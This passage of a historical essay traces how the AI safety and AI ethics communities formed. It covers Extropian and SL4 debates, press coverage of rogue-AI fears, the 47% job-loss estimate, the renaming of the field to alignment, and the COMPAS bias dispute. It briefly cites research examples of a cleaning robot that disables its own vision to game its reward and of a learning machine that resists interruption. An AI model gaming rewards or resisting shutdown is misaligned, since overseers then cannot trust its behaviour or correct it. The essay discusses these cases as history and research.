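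Hughes also reopened the argument about productivity that Daniel Bell had won in 1965. He thought the figures now supported Bell's opponents, because the United States had lost 2.7 million jobs since 2001 while output per hour kept rising. But a recession followed by weak demand can produce the same figures for a year or two. Even Brain conceded that the country might still be able to "grow ourselves out" of the problem, and unemployment did fall over the next three years.

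Hughes then contrasted Brain's view with Hanson's. In his essay "If Uploads Come First", Hanson had imagined uploads, copies of human minds that run on computers. Because anyone could copy a good worker cheaply, almost everybody would end up unemployed or on subsistence wages, while a small elite grew enormously rich. According to Hughes, Hanson advised people to own shares. If voters objected to uploads, Hanson wanted politicians to tax uploads and compensate the people who lost out, rather than ban the technology. Hughes wanted a basic income for everyone, and he noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had proposed something similar, a state pension that began at birth.

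The same circle of people was discussing both who would control AI and who would get paid. Hanson is the best example, since he wrote economic papers on machine labour and later debated Yudkowsky in public about how suddenly AI would take off. The evidence for Hughes is weaker, because he led a movement in which people argued about runaway AI, but his essay is entirely about income. People on the forums did not connect the two fears. Yudkowsky thought job loss would hardly matter if AI took off quickly, and Brain assumed in his plan that the robots would obey.

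### "3 Laws Unsafe"

In the summer of 2004, the Singularity Institute tried to use a popular robot story, the film *I, Robot*, to recruit people. Twentieth Century Fox was about to release the film, which starred Will Smith as a detective who distrusts robots and took its title and the Three Laws of Robotics from Asimov.

By May, members of the Extropians' newer list, extropy-chat, were discussing the planned campaign. One worried that an AI might decide it was a god rather than a robot, and so was no longer bound by laws for robots. Tymes (2004), in *"3 Laws Unsafe" by the Singularity Institute*, thought programmers could avoid this by having the machine refer to itself as "this unit". But he agreed with the larger point, and recalled that many of Asimov's plots depended on ways around the laws.

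The press release went out on 15 July, the day before the film opened. In *Singularity Institute Announces "3 Laws Unsafe" Campaign*, Tyler Emerson (2004), the institute's executive director, called the film "a wonderful chance to engage more people about the perils and promise" of AI research. He said that the constraints in the film looked dangerous and that the institute was working on "a mind that is humane in nature". The campaign's website would have articles by several authors, weekly polls, a blog, a newsletter and a reading list. Michael Anissimov, the advocacy director, credited Kurzweil and Joy with informing the public but said much more awareness was needed. Emerson sent the same text to SL4.

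The headline announced a "website on AI ethics", and Anissimov also called the subject "AI ethics and strategy". So in 2004 the institute, an organisation at the centre of what became AI safety, called its work AI ethics. It used the term to mean how to give a machine good morals. The community that now uses the name mainly studies what people and companies do with machines. Nothing suggests that this community took the name from the institute, and academics were starting to write about robot ethics in the same years.

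Emerson also promoted the campaign on Slashdot, under the username tyleremerson. On 16 July the site published his notice above a reader's review of the film, by Rob Carr, in a post titled *I, Robot Hits the Theaters*. The post got 639 comments, many of them about the film. Several readers objected that Asimov's stories were already about the laws going wrong, so the institute was announcing something every fan knew. Another replied that plenty of people who had never read the stories still treated the laws as real.

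Some of the readers had reached conclusions similar to the institute's by thinking about ordinary software. One asked how a robot could judge whether an action would cause harm when people often can't. Another imagined a bug that multiplied the rule against harming people by a negative number, so that the robot tried to kill as many people as possible. A third argued that smarter robots would be safer because they would foresee more dangers. The reply was that in Asimov's stories the smartest robots were the most likely to put humanity as a whole ahead of individual people.

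The campaign is direct evidence that a popular story influenced the institute's publicity, since Emerson said so himself. But it is poor evidence that the story influenced the research, because Yudkowsky had rejected Asimov's laws three years before the film came out, and the institute did not change its aims to suit the film.

### Who took part

The memoir of SL4 describes one person's route through these forums. The writer joined the Extropians list in the late 1990s, probably by following something from Slashdot, and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". They then went on to SL4, the blog where Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote, and LessWrong, and finally moved to Berkeley and did some original work on AI safety. Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded the writer that AI was dangerous, and the memoir mentions no film. Because this is one person's account, written more than twenty years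 after the first events it describes, it can show that the lists recruited people but not how many came for the same reasons.

The writer remembers six prominent people from that period: Finney, Hanson, Goertzel, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the Extropian philosopher Max More, and the only woman, Christine Peterson, who promoted nanotechnology. Slashdot was far larger and had at least one reader who had worked in service jobs, but most of its commenters wrote about cashiers and cleaners from a customer's point of view.

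Labour and civil rights leaders had signed the 1964 memorandum, but no comparable figures took part in these discussions. Brain measured inequality by income, whereas the memorandum had stressed race. Hibbard wanted a campaign for safe AI like the consumer, environmental and social justice movements, but he proposed it on a mailing list where, by his own account, most members opposed regulation.

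Outsiders would also have had trouble finding the older arguments. In 2012 a commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of AI risk found that the site hosting the Extropians archive blocked search engines, so its messages didn't appear in Google. The commenter posted a copy that search engines could read.

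## Press coverage from 2009 to 2017 and how safety researchers kept their distance from robot images

Newspapers wrote about AI far more often after 2009, and a growing share of the articles expressed fears that machines would escape control or take jobs. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, measured the change in the *New York Times*. They searched the more than 3 million articles the newspaper had published since 1986 and kept the roughly 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers rated how optimistic each paragraph was and selected from a list any hopes and fears they recognised in it.

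Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if at least one of the three workers had ticked it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the ticked paragraphs were false alarms. Requiring two ticks would have removed the false alarms, but also about four in ten of the genuine cases.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. But the share of AI articles that mentioned a fear of losing control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Worries about lost jobs also rose sharply, while hopes that AI would make work easier became rarer. The data on loss of control are thin, with only 231 mentions in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. As a check, Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their labelled paragraphs and found a similar rise in Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015. Newspaper editors didn't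 select these posts, though Reddit's users don't represent the general public.

Concerns about ethics also rose, but the label covered machines that lack moral reasoning, which is not what AI ethics researchers study. One of the examples was a 2015 article about the fears of the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The list had no entry for discrimination or for machines that enrich their owners, so coverage of inequality in the *Times* could have doubled without affecting these results. By contrast, *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes a later scheme for counting articles that separates existential from immediate risks, the same distinction that divides the two communities.

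The choice of search words also affects the results. Fast and Horvitz also studied short summaries of *Times* articles from 1956 to 1986, and found the first worry about AI and jobs in the early 1980s. But the *Times* had put Donald Michael's forecast of mass unemployment on its front page in 1962. People then talked about "automation" and "cybernation", so a search for AI and robots misses most of that scare.

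### The 47% estimate

The job-loss story returned when *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of computerisation.

1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about. They marked an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not.
2. They described 702 occupations by nine scores from a US government database. The scores measured things machines were bad at, such as working with the hands in cramped spaces, having original ideas, and persuading or caring for people.
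3. A statistical model learned from the 70 marked occupations how the scores related to the marks. It then gave every occupation a number *f* and converted it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so that an *f* of zero means 50%.
4. They added up the jobs in all occupations with a probability above 70%.

The 47% is therefore the share of jobs in 2010 that resembled, on nine scores, the jobs a group of researchers thought a computer could do. Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the researchers' labels for the other half. It scored 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction would score 1. This result shows that the researchers' judgments were consistent, but it doesn't show whether they were right.

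"We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," Frey and Osborne wrote in "The Future of Employment". Their estimate left out wages, regulation and public resistance, and they gave the timing only as an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". Luther Gulick's 1950 percentages for factory and office jobs were the same kind of estimate.

Few headlines included the study's qualifications. Two economists writing in The Conversation traced most headlines about massive job losses to this one study, and Axios (2019) said it ignited "robot hysteria". Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, protested that their estimate "wasn't even a prediction" and that they had never meant to suggest an employment apocalypse.

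They were partly to blame for the misreading. The 2013 paper also described a first wave in which most transport workers and the bulk of office staff were "likely to be substituted by computer capital". In 2015, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, they worked with the BBC on "Will a robot take your job?", a web tool that let people look up their occupation.

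Other researchers reused the 70 marks and got much lower figures, 9% in a study from Mannheim and 14% in one from the OECD. Some of the gap between 14% and 47% comes from the cut-off, which counted only jobs with at least a 70% chance of automation. The OECD put another 32% of jobs between 50% and 70%, so a 50% cut-off would raise its figure from 14% to 46%. Osborne and Frey objected that the Mannheim team had used workers' sex, education and income to predict automation, so that a taxi driver with a doctorate was rated safer than one without.

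Osborne and Frey's method also had odd results. The experts had marked waiters as safe from automation, but the model classified them as at risk. Osborne and Frey thought a new restaurant chain without waiters had proved the model right, though the chain closed its last restaurants in 2019.

*Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the Washington think tank ITIF, compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with later employment and found that high-scoring occupations were only slightly more likely to have lost jobs. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but a weaker one of an estimate of what machines could technically do. The ranking of occupations has held up less well than the 47 percent total. Frey and Osborne considered mathematicians safe because their work is creative, but language models became good at mathematics well before robots could reliably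 clean a hotel room.

Martin Ford's *Rise of the Robots* (2015) brought the story to business readers and won the *Financial Times* and McKinsey prize for business book of the year. Ford argued that paralegals, office workers and even programmers would lose work to software, and that new industries would rarely employ many people. He discussed the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 and proposed a similar remedy, a guaranteed basic income. Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropians list, replied that regulation, demographics and changes in how firms organise work could also explain the weak labour market. Prospect's *Droids won't steal your job; they could make you rich* (2017) treated worry about robots as a fashion that followed worries about debt in 2008 and inequality in 2014.

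The most famous number in the job-loss story, 47%, came from work with close ties to AI safety. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) covers the Oxford research group that Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study existential risk and other very large questions. It lists Frey and Osborne's work among the projects that grew out of a technology programme linked to the institute, and calls the 47% claim "misunderstood". *The Future of Employment* cites Bostrom, Sandberg and Hanson on copying human brains into computers. So in 2013, people who worried about jobs and people who worried about extinction were reading each other's work. But the work on jobs continued in a separate Oxford programme, while the institute made AI safety one of its main subjects.

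### The 2009 panel

Fast and Horvitz noticed that the rise in coverage followed a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. They did not claim that the story caused the rise, and neural networks were improving at about the same time. Eric Horvitz had called the meeting himself. In 2008, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, he had set up a panel to consider the long-term future of AI.

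The panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that one group had examined the concerns of "lay people", which science fiction had popularised for decades. Most members doubted an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen. The group suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning their attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Other groups discussed privacy, malicious software that learns, legal liability for a machine's mistakes, and robots that pretend to have feelings. The interim report does not mention discrimination or unemployment.

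The chairs named popular novels and films as part of what they were answering, and did so at the time, which is strong evidence that the rogue-machine story influenced AI researchers. The panel was also doing what Gieryn calls boundary work, separating a serious subject from the preoccupations of novelists and futurists. But the panel members were mainstream AI researchers, and the people they were distancing themselves from included the founders of AI safety. They also called for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems to minimise unexpected outcomes, which is a reasonable description of much of the safety work that followed.

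The panel did not work well as reassurance. The *Times* described scientists "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Fast and Horvitz later quoted that article as an example of the fear they were measuring.

Many AI researchers changed their minds over the next five years. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings from outside the field "too alarmist". He attributed the change mainly to machine perception, which had finally started to work after more than fifty years, so that planning and reasoning methods could be applied to what a machine perceived. He did not list films or press campaigns among his reasons. Horvitz meanwhile turned the panel's one-year exercise into a permanent one, which he described in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial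 Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014).

### "Terminator Studies"

In 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was moving to Cambridge, where he introduced Tallinn to the cosmologist Martin Rees, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

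In November 2012, the University of Cambridge announced a plan for a centre to study threats to humanity, including biotechnology, nanotechnology, extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence". The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* mentioned only artificial intelligence in its headline, above a photograph of the Terminator. *Cambridge to begin 'Terminator Studies'*, in the Manchester student newspaper The Mancunion, used a nickname the centre already had.

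A LessWrong reader checked the 16 news stories linked in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) for references to the *Terminator* films. Eight had a picture from the films and 11 mentioned them in the text. Only *New Scientist* avoided the films, their star and HAL altogether. The sample is tiny and covers only the stories people happened to post, but it strongly suggests that editors readily used *Terminator* to present the subject.

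The founders had wanted publicity, though. In the same thread, a manager at the Future of Humanity Institute said the Cambridge group had run a "deliberate and well-orchestrated" media campaign while the centre had no employees and was still raising money. He was pleased that the phrase "existential risk" was reaching the public at all.

Price told reporters that he wanted to advance the subject in "the respectable scientific community", and that the danger was "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Two months later, in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) wrote that people who worried about these dangers mostly feared accidents with "dumb optimizers". He imagined an automated furniture factory that takes over resources people need to survive and uses them to make more furniture. Wiener's 1960 bottle factory had the same fault on a smaller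 scale. Price also admitted that the subject had "image problems".

Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute tried to explain those problems in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a blog post for the Oxford Uehiro Centre. He argued that people quickly judge from surface features whether an idea is too silly to consider, and that anything associated with a silly idea seems silly too. An old university studying wild threats makes a good story. Journalists illustrate it with the image everyone knows, even when the researchers have explained that they mean something else. Other journalists then learn from the pictures what the subject is about and copy them.

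Sandberg thought researchers had a few options, none of them good. They could choose a name so dull that newspapers would leave them alone, such as "reducing the risk of intelligence excursions", but funders might ignore them too. They could play down everything radical, but they would soon be spending their time silencing bolder colleagues or arguing that those colleagues weren't doing proper research. He preferred to build slowly from one sensible claim to the next, and warned that this might take a lifetime.

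### Loud warnings and quiet research

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and sold well. That October, Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon." Sandberg had earlier used demon-summoning as his example of a risk too silly to investigate. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Newspapers again used the Terminator in their coverage.

The research community's own statement was much calmer. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that Tallinn had helped to found, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. Their open letter called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) reports that more than 8,000 people had signed it. Part of its appeal was surely that researchers could sign it without agreeing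 with Hawking.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI and published in June 2016, took the calm approach furthest. It dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague. Its main example was an office-cleaning robot, which looked nothing like the threatening robots in films and was simple enough for a graduate student to simulate in a week. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer, or, if it earns reward for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision.

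Publicity probably helped the field too, alongside the quiet approach. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, think that the publicity for *Superintelligence*, including praise from Musk and Bill Gates, may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. Sandberg also says his institute's funding rose substantially after the book's success. Its researchers won $1.8 million in the Future of Life Institute's first round of grants in 2015. Most of the money for that round came from Musk, who had talked about AI using the kind of demon imagery that the researchers avoided.

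### From Friendly AI to AI safety to alignment

The field changed its vocabulary over the same years. "AI safety" replaced "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term from 2001, around 2015, and by about 2021 "alignment" had become the more common name for technical work on extinction risk. The change could be read as an effort to avoid robot images, since "friendly" and "unfriendly" both make a machine sound like a film character.

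The evidence better fits a broader motive, the wish for scientific credibility. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that his colleagues began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. They needed to convince reviewers who wanted to see experiments and had probably never confused their work with science fiction films. The word "safety" suited that purpose because it also covered self-driving cars that crash, and an engineer could work on it without holding any view about the end of the world. Robot imagery helped make the subject look unscientific, but no founder seems to have given it as the reason for a new name.

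Other details count against the simpler explanation that the field only wanted to look ordinary. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute just after selling its old name and annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation. The word it gave up, "Singularity", suggests Kurzweil more than killer robots. Selman, a mainstream computer scientist, was still using the phrase "Friendly AI by design" in about 2014. "Alignment" is narrower than "safety", so people who adopted it gave up some of the breadth that had made the field respectable. Some went further and started to say "existential safety", because "safety" had come to mean too many things.

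Not everyone wanted to distance AI safety from stories of robot threat. Burden and colleagues open their history with *Frankenstein* and Asimov, and describe alignment as a refined version of the old fear that creations will turn on their makers.

### Where "killer robots" helped

Unlike safety researchers, campaigners against autonomous weapons put the film image in their name. Human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. By the end of that year, the countries in the UN forum that had negotiated over landmines and blinding lasers had agreed to discuss weapons that select and kill targets on their own. A July 2015 open letter opposing such weapons was eventually signed by 4,500 AI and robotics researchers.

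The campaign could also change what institutions did. In April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, over a centre it ran with an arms company, and KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. The same month, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract. Belfield, who recounts these cases, worked at the Cambridge centre that the press had called Terminator Studies.

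He writes about a single "AI community" that includes both people working on fairness and people working on extinction. That is some evidence that the weapons issue united the two sides, though he was arguing that the community had influence and so had reason to stress its unity. AI ethics was also barely organised as a field when the campaign began. Selman had predicted in his slides that AI researchers could reach consensus on banning lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying technology, such as face recognition, would be much harder.

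"Killer robots" probably worked here because the phrase is nearly accurate. An autonomous weapon is a machine designed to kill people. Nobody has to believe that it will develop a will of its own, and the government that ordered it and the company that built it are clearly responsible. The victims would often be people with little power, so the inequality story had a place in the campaign too. The campaign asked for a treaty, which is a familiar remedy. None of this would have helped Price, because his furniture factory has no enemy and breaks no obvious law.

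The image attracted attention and signatures, but there was still no ban when Belfield wrote. He pointed out that campaigners had no figures on humanitarian harm to compare with those for landmines, because armies had not yet deployed the weapons.

### What respectability cost

Safety researchers benefited from keeping their distance from robot images. Their papers appeared at the main AI conferences, students could write dissertations on the subject, and donors funded the work. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation, gave the Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

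Focusing on accidents narrowed the subject. An accident is something nobody wanted, so the term leaves out the harms that follow when a machine does what its owner wants. *Concrete Problems* named fairness, privacy and economic effects as important but left them to others. It discusses how a cleaning robot might break a vase or damage itself, but its focus on accidents gives it no reason to discuss what happened to the person who used to clean the office, or who collects the savings.

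Still, any new science has to start with problems small enough to solve, and researchers can test their ideas in an experiment on a simulated vase, which they can't do with an argument about superintelligence. The narrow focus also didn't last everywhere. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute started a programme on AI governance because its researchers had concluded that even a complete technical solution would not ensure that companies and governments used it.

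Ethics and safety researchers were organising separately before the accident framing appeared, so it cannot have started the split. The first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning took place in December 2014, a month before the Puerto Rico conference and eighteen months before *Concrete Problems*. The framing did make it easier for each group to treat the other's subject as someone else's job, and critics were quick to object to this division of labour. In the same week of June 2016 that *Concrete Problems* appeared, the researcher Kate Crawford argued in a *New York Times* essay that the worry about superintelligent machines was hiding the discrimination already built into ordinary ones.

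## Inequality: how AI ethics defined itself against the rogue-robot story

A decade before Crawford's essay, researchers had put runaway robots and the gap between rich and poor on the same list, along with unemployment, war and the care of old people.

The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 for the ethics that should guide how people design, make and use robots. In January 2004 his organisation brought roboticists together with philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and theologians at a symposium in Sanremo. *The Birth of Roboethics* (Veruggio, 2005) described the surrounding debate, citing Bill Joy's warning in *Wired* and a similar one from the nuclear physicist Joseph Rotblat, who feared thinking robots that could copy themselves. Veruggio thought such questions were justified, though sometimes put dramatically. His own list of problems began with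 machines that replace workers, followed by patents that make robots too expensive for most people, wars in which the attacker loses no lives, and the question of who is responsible for what a robot does.

The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui sorted the people at Sanremo by their attitude to ethics. Some had no interest in it. Some cared about "short-term" questions, such as whether a robot that helps elderly people respects social conventions. Others cared about "long-term" questions, such as the digital divide between rich and poor countries. In later arguments about AI, "long-term" usually meant extinction, and inequality became a "near-term" question.

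Fear of dangerous robots clearly influenced this early work. Veruggio wrote that the public was already asking whether robots could endanger humankind, and he wanted roboticists to take up ethics before public anger forced them to, as it had forced nuclear physicists. But he and his colleagues soon narrowed the subject. In 2006, more than 50 people contributed to a plan for the field, which Veruggio summarised in *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. They looked only ten years ahead, set robot consciousness aside as premature, and concentrated on the ethics of the people who make and use robots. They also listed technology's effects on the global distribution of wealth and power among the issues to consider. Veruggio also remarked that rebellious machines recur in European literature but not in Japanese mythology, where machines are friendly.

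### Machines with morals

A second group asked how to make the machine itself behave ethically, and called this machine ethics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on it in autumn 2005. According to the symposium's description on the AAAI site, the idea of autonomous machines without ethics was arguably "at the root of all fear concerning machine intelligence". The organisers presented their research partly as a remedy for that fear.

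Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about politics two years earlier, sent them a paper that combined all three popular stories. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) argued that societies had moved towards equal rights partly because people are roughly equal in intelligence. Machines far more intelligent than people would end that rough equality. They would eventually do every job better and more cheaply than people, causing 100% unemployment just when they could make everyone wealthy. They might also rule or own the world, "for themselves or more likely for a human elite".

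The organisers rejected Hibbard's paper but invited him to present a poster. In *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, he complained that the published papers contained no serious discussion of mass unemployment, and that the one author who took up Joy's warning did so only to rebut it. Hibbard was not a neutral judge, since his paper had been rejected, but his complaint is good evidence that job loss was a marginal subject in machine ethics from the start.

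Some people still read work from both sides of what later became the split between AI ethics and AI safety. Writing from the field of computer ethics, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather responded to Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in *Robot Ethics*. They argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would drop any sympathy for humans if that sympathy did not fit its nature, so engineers should build machines with natures like ours and treat them as equals. Yudkowsky would surely have replied that people are a poor model because they evolved to desire power. In 2008, Sharkey could still cover care robots and battlefield robots in a single *Science* article, *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*.

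### Safety researchers leave machine ethics

The first open break came from people worried about superintelligence. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, called attempts to let machines make ethical decisions "misguided" in a paper subtitled "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach" (Yampolskiy, in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*). Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) developed the argument in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. They listed about a dozen overlapping names for work on ethical machines, including machine ethics, roboethics and Friendly AI, and complained that the work had made no real progress. Most papers, they wrote, were about whether to build Kantian, utilitarian or some other morality into machines, and covered only machines of roughly human intelligence or less.

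Yampolskiy and Fox thought that a machine much smarter than people could get around any rules imposed on it. They wanted engineers to prove that a machine would keep its human-friendly values as it improved itself, and called this work "AI Safety Engineering". They also warned against reasoning from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he had chosen because they produced good plots. So they were separating their subject from both moral philosophy and science fiction.

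The people they left behind were mostly not the people who later built AI ethics. Bristow and colleagues do count machine ethics as a root of AI ethics, but only one of several. Philosophers continued to treat more of these subjects together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* still covers bias, machine ethics and superintelligence in one entry. The two groups therefore had largely separate origins and met later, rather than starting as one community that split down the middle. When they met, each thought the other was working on the wrong problem.

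### Computers that were already unfair

People criticised computers for strengthening existing power long before anyone used the term AI ethics. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (Birhane, Ruane and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the Kansas City police, who began using a computer in the 1960s to help decide where to send officers. The data included the race of people arrested and the number of crimes in each area, and the system led to heavier surveillance of the city's Black residents. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had helped automate American banking, argued that computers had let institutions keep their power when they might otherwise have had to change.

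In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. They described three sources of bias: society, technical choices, and use in a setting the designers did not expect. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for first names common among Black people were 25% more likely to bring up advertisements for criminal-record checks. The publication list on Crawford's website shows that Crawford was writing about the politics of "big data" by 2014.

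None of this work depended on robots, or even on the term AI. But part of it shares a forerunner with the rogue-machine story, Norbert Wiener. Borenstein (2021), in *AI Ethics*, notes that the philosopher Terry Bynum dates computer ethics to Wiener's books of 1948 and 1950. Some readers of LessWrong also saw Wiener as a forerunner.

### The risk score

In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the investigation that became the standard example of algorithmic bias. *Machine Bias* examined COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Judges in many American courts saw these scores. The reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

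The program was a mediocre forecaster. When it predicted that someone would reoffend, it was right for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white ones, as Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reported. Its predictions of violent crime came true only 20% of the time. The larger difference was in its mistakes:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
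|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a medium or high score | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Did reoffend, but had a low score | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe replied that the program treated the races equally, because a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this predictive parity. ProPublica had instead tested for error rate balance, which means that people who behave the same way afterwards face the same risk of a wrong label, regardless of race.

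The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that a score generally cannot pass both tests. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, started from an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

Here *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. *PPV* is the share of flagged people who reoffend. *FPR* is the share of non-reoffenders the program flags, and *FNR* is the share of reoffenders it misses. If two groups have the same *PPV* but different *p*, they cannot have both the same *FPR* and the same *FNR*.

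In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Consider a hypothetical program that has no access to anyone's race. In each group, it flags 60% of future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags go on to reoffend. Among 1,000 Black defendants, it would correctly flag 306 of the 510 who reoffend and wrongly flag 204 of the other 490, or 42%. Among 1,000 white defendants, it would correctly flag 234 of the 390 who reoffend and wrongly flag 156 of the other 610, or 26%. The program applies one standard to everyone and still produces much of the gap that the reporters found.

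Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and she did not conclude that the score was fair. She also calculated how the gap in error rates could affect sentences. If judges gave everyone with a high score a sentence two years longer than everyone else, then with ProPublica's error rates, Black defendants who would never reoffend would serve on average about five months more than white defendants who would never reoffend. She found a large gap at a stricter cut-off for "high risk" too, after some critics had objected that the reporters set theirs too low.

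ProPublica answered the company by quoting the view that a score can look unbiased to the judge and biased to the defendant. This is a reasonable way to put the choice, because a judge wants to know what a high score means, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the odds of getting one. The records also have a problem that no formula can fix. They show who faced new charges, so if police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the 51% partly measures policing.

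Unlike a rogue machine, the program in this case did what its makers designed it to do and had no goals of its own. The dispute was over what courts should want from it. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) credits investigations by civil society groups with adding to researchers' interest in fairness, but gives stories about superintelligence no comparable role.

### Crawford's two articles

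Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* for The New York Times a month after the investigation appeared. She begins with the fears of people such as Elon Musk and Nick Bostrom, and observes that warnings about "the singularity" have attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She then dismisses this "hand-wringing" as a distraction from problems that may already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. She argues that programmers are building sexism, racism and other discrimination into the algorithms that sort people and choose which advertisements they see.

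This opening makes sense for a general newspaper. In 2016 most readers had probably heard that AI might destroy humanity but had never heard of risk scores, so Crawford could use the familiar story to introduce them. In doing so she simplified her opponents' position, since Bostrom had deliberately avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence* because of its associations.

Later in the essay, in a passage that Boing Boing quoted, she argued that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat might be "an artificially intelligent apex predator". For people who already faced bias, she wrote, "the threats are here". People may overlook harms they never suffer, which could explain why rich men funded research on superintelligence before research on bias, but it doesn't show whether the danger they feared is real.

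In that passage, Crawford set her argument against Musk and Bostrom without mentioning Hollywood. The Boing Boing blogger added the *Terminator* reference, telling readers that Crawford was asking why rich white men feared "Skynet-like apex-predators". British newspapers had likewise brought Hollywood into their coverage of Huw Price's centre in Cambridge in 2012.

That October she returned to the subject in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, a commentary for *Nature* written with the law professor Ryan Calo (Crawford and Calo, 2016). The two had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI. They complained that there was no agreed method for measuring how AI systems in hospitals and courts affect people over time, and they quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who had written that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over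 the world".

The *Nature* article has the same target as the essay but a more careful argument. Crawford and Calo described three existing responses to worries about AI, and said that all three were valuable but not enough:

- Companies comply with laws and good practice, often only after a scandal. Google, for instance, changed its image software after it had labelled a Black couple as gorillas.
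- Designers ask likely users about their values and build those values into the product. This assumes that the product should exist.
- Commentators use thought experiments, such as a superintelligence that takes over the world or a driverless car that must choose whom to kill.

Crawford and Calo classed a proposed "red button" for stopping AI systems as company compliance. The paper they cited for it is safety research, with an author from Bostrom's institute, about how to build a learning machine that does not learn to resist interruption. They saw it as corporate caution, though safety researchers considered it a central problem.

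Crawford and Calo proposed "social-systems analysis", which means studying a system's effects on everyone it touches, from the first idea to its regulation. Chicago police, for example, used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the algorithm made those people more likely to become police targets and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo would have asked where the police data came from, consulted the neighbourhoods, and checked whether the police also used such methods to find officers likely to commit misconduct.

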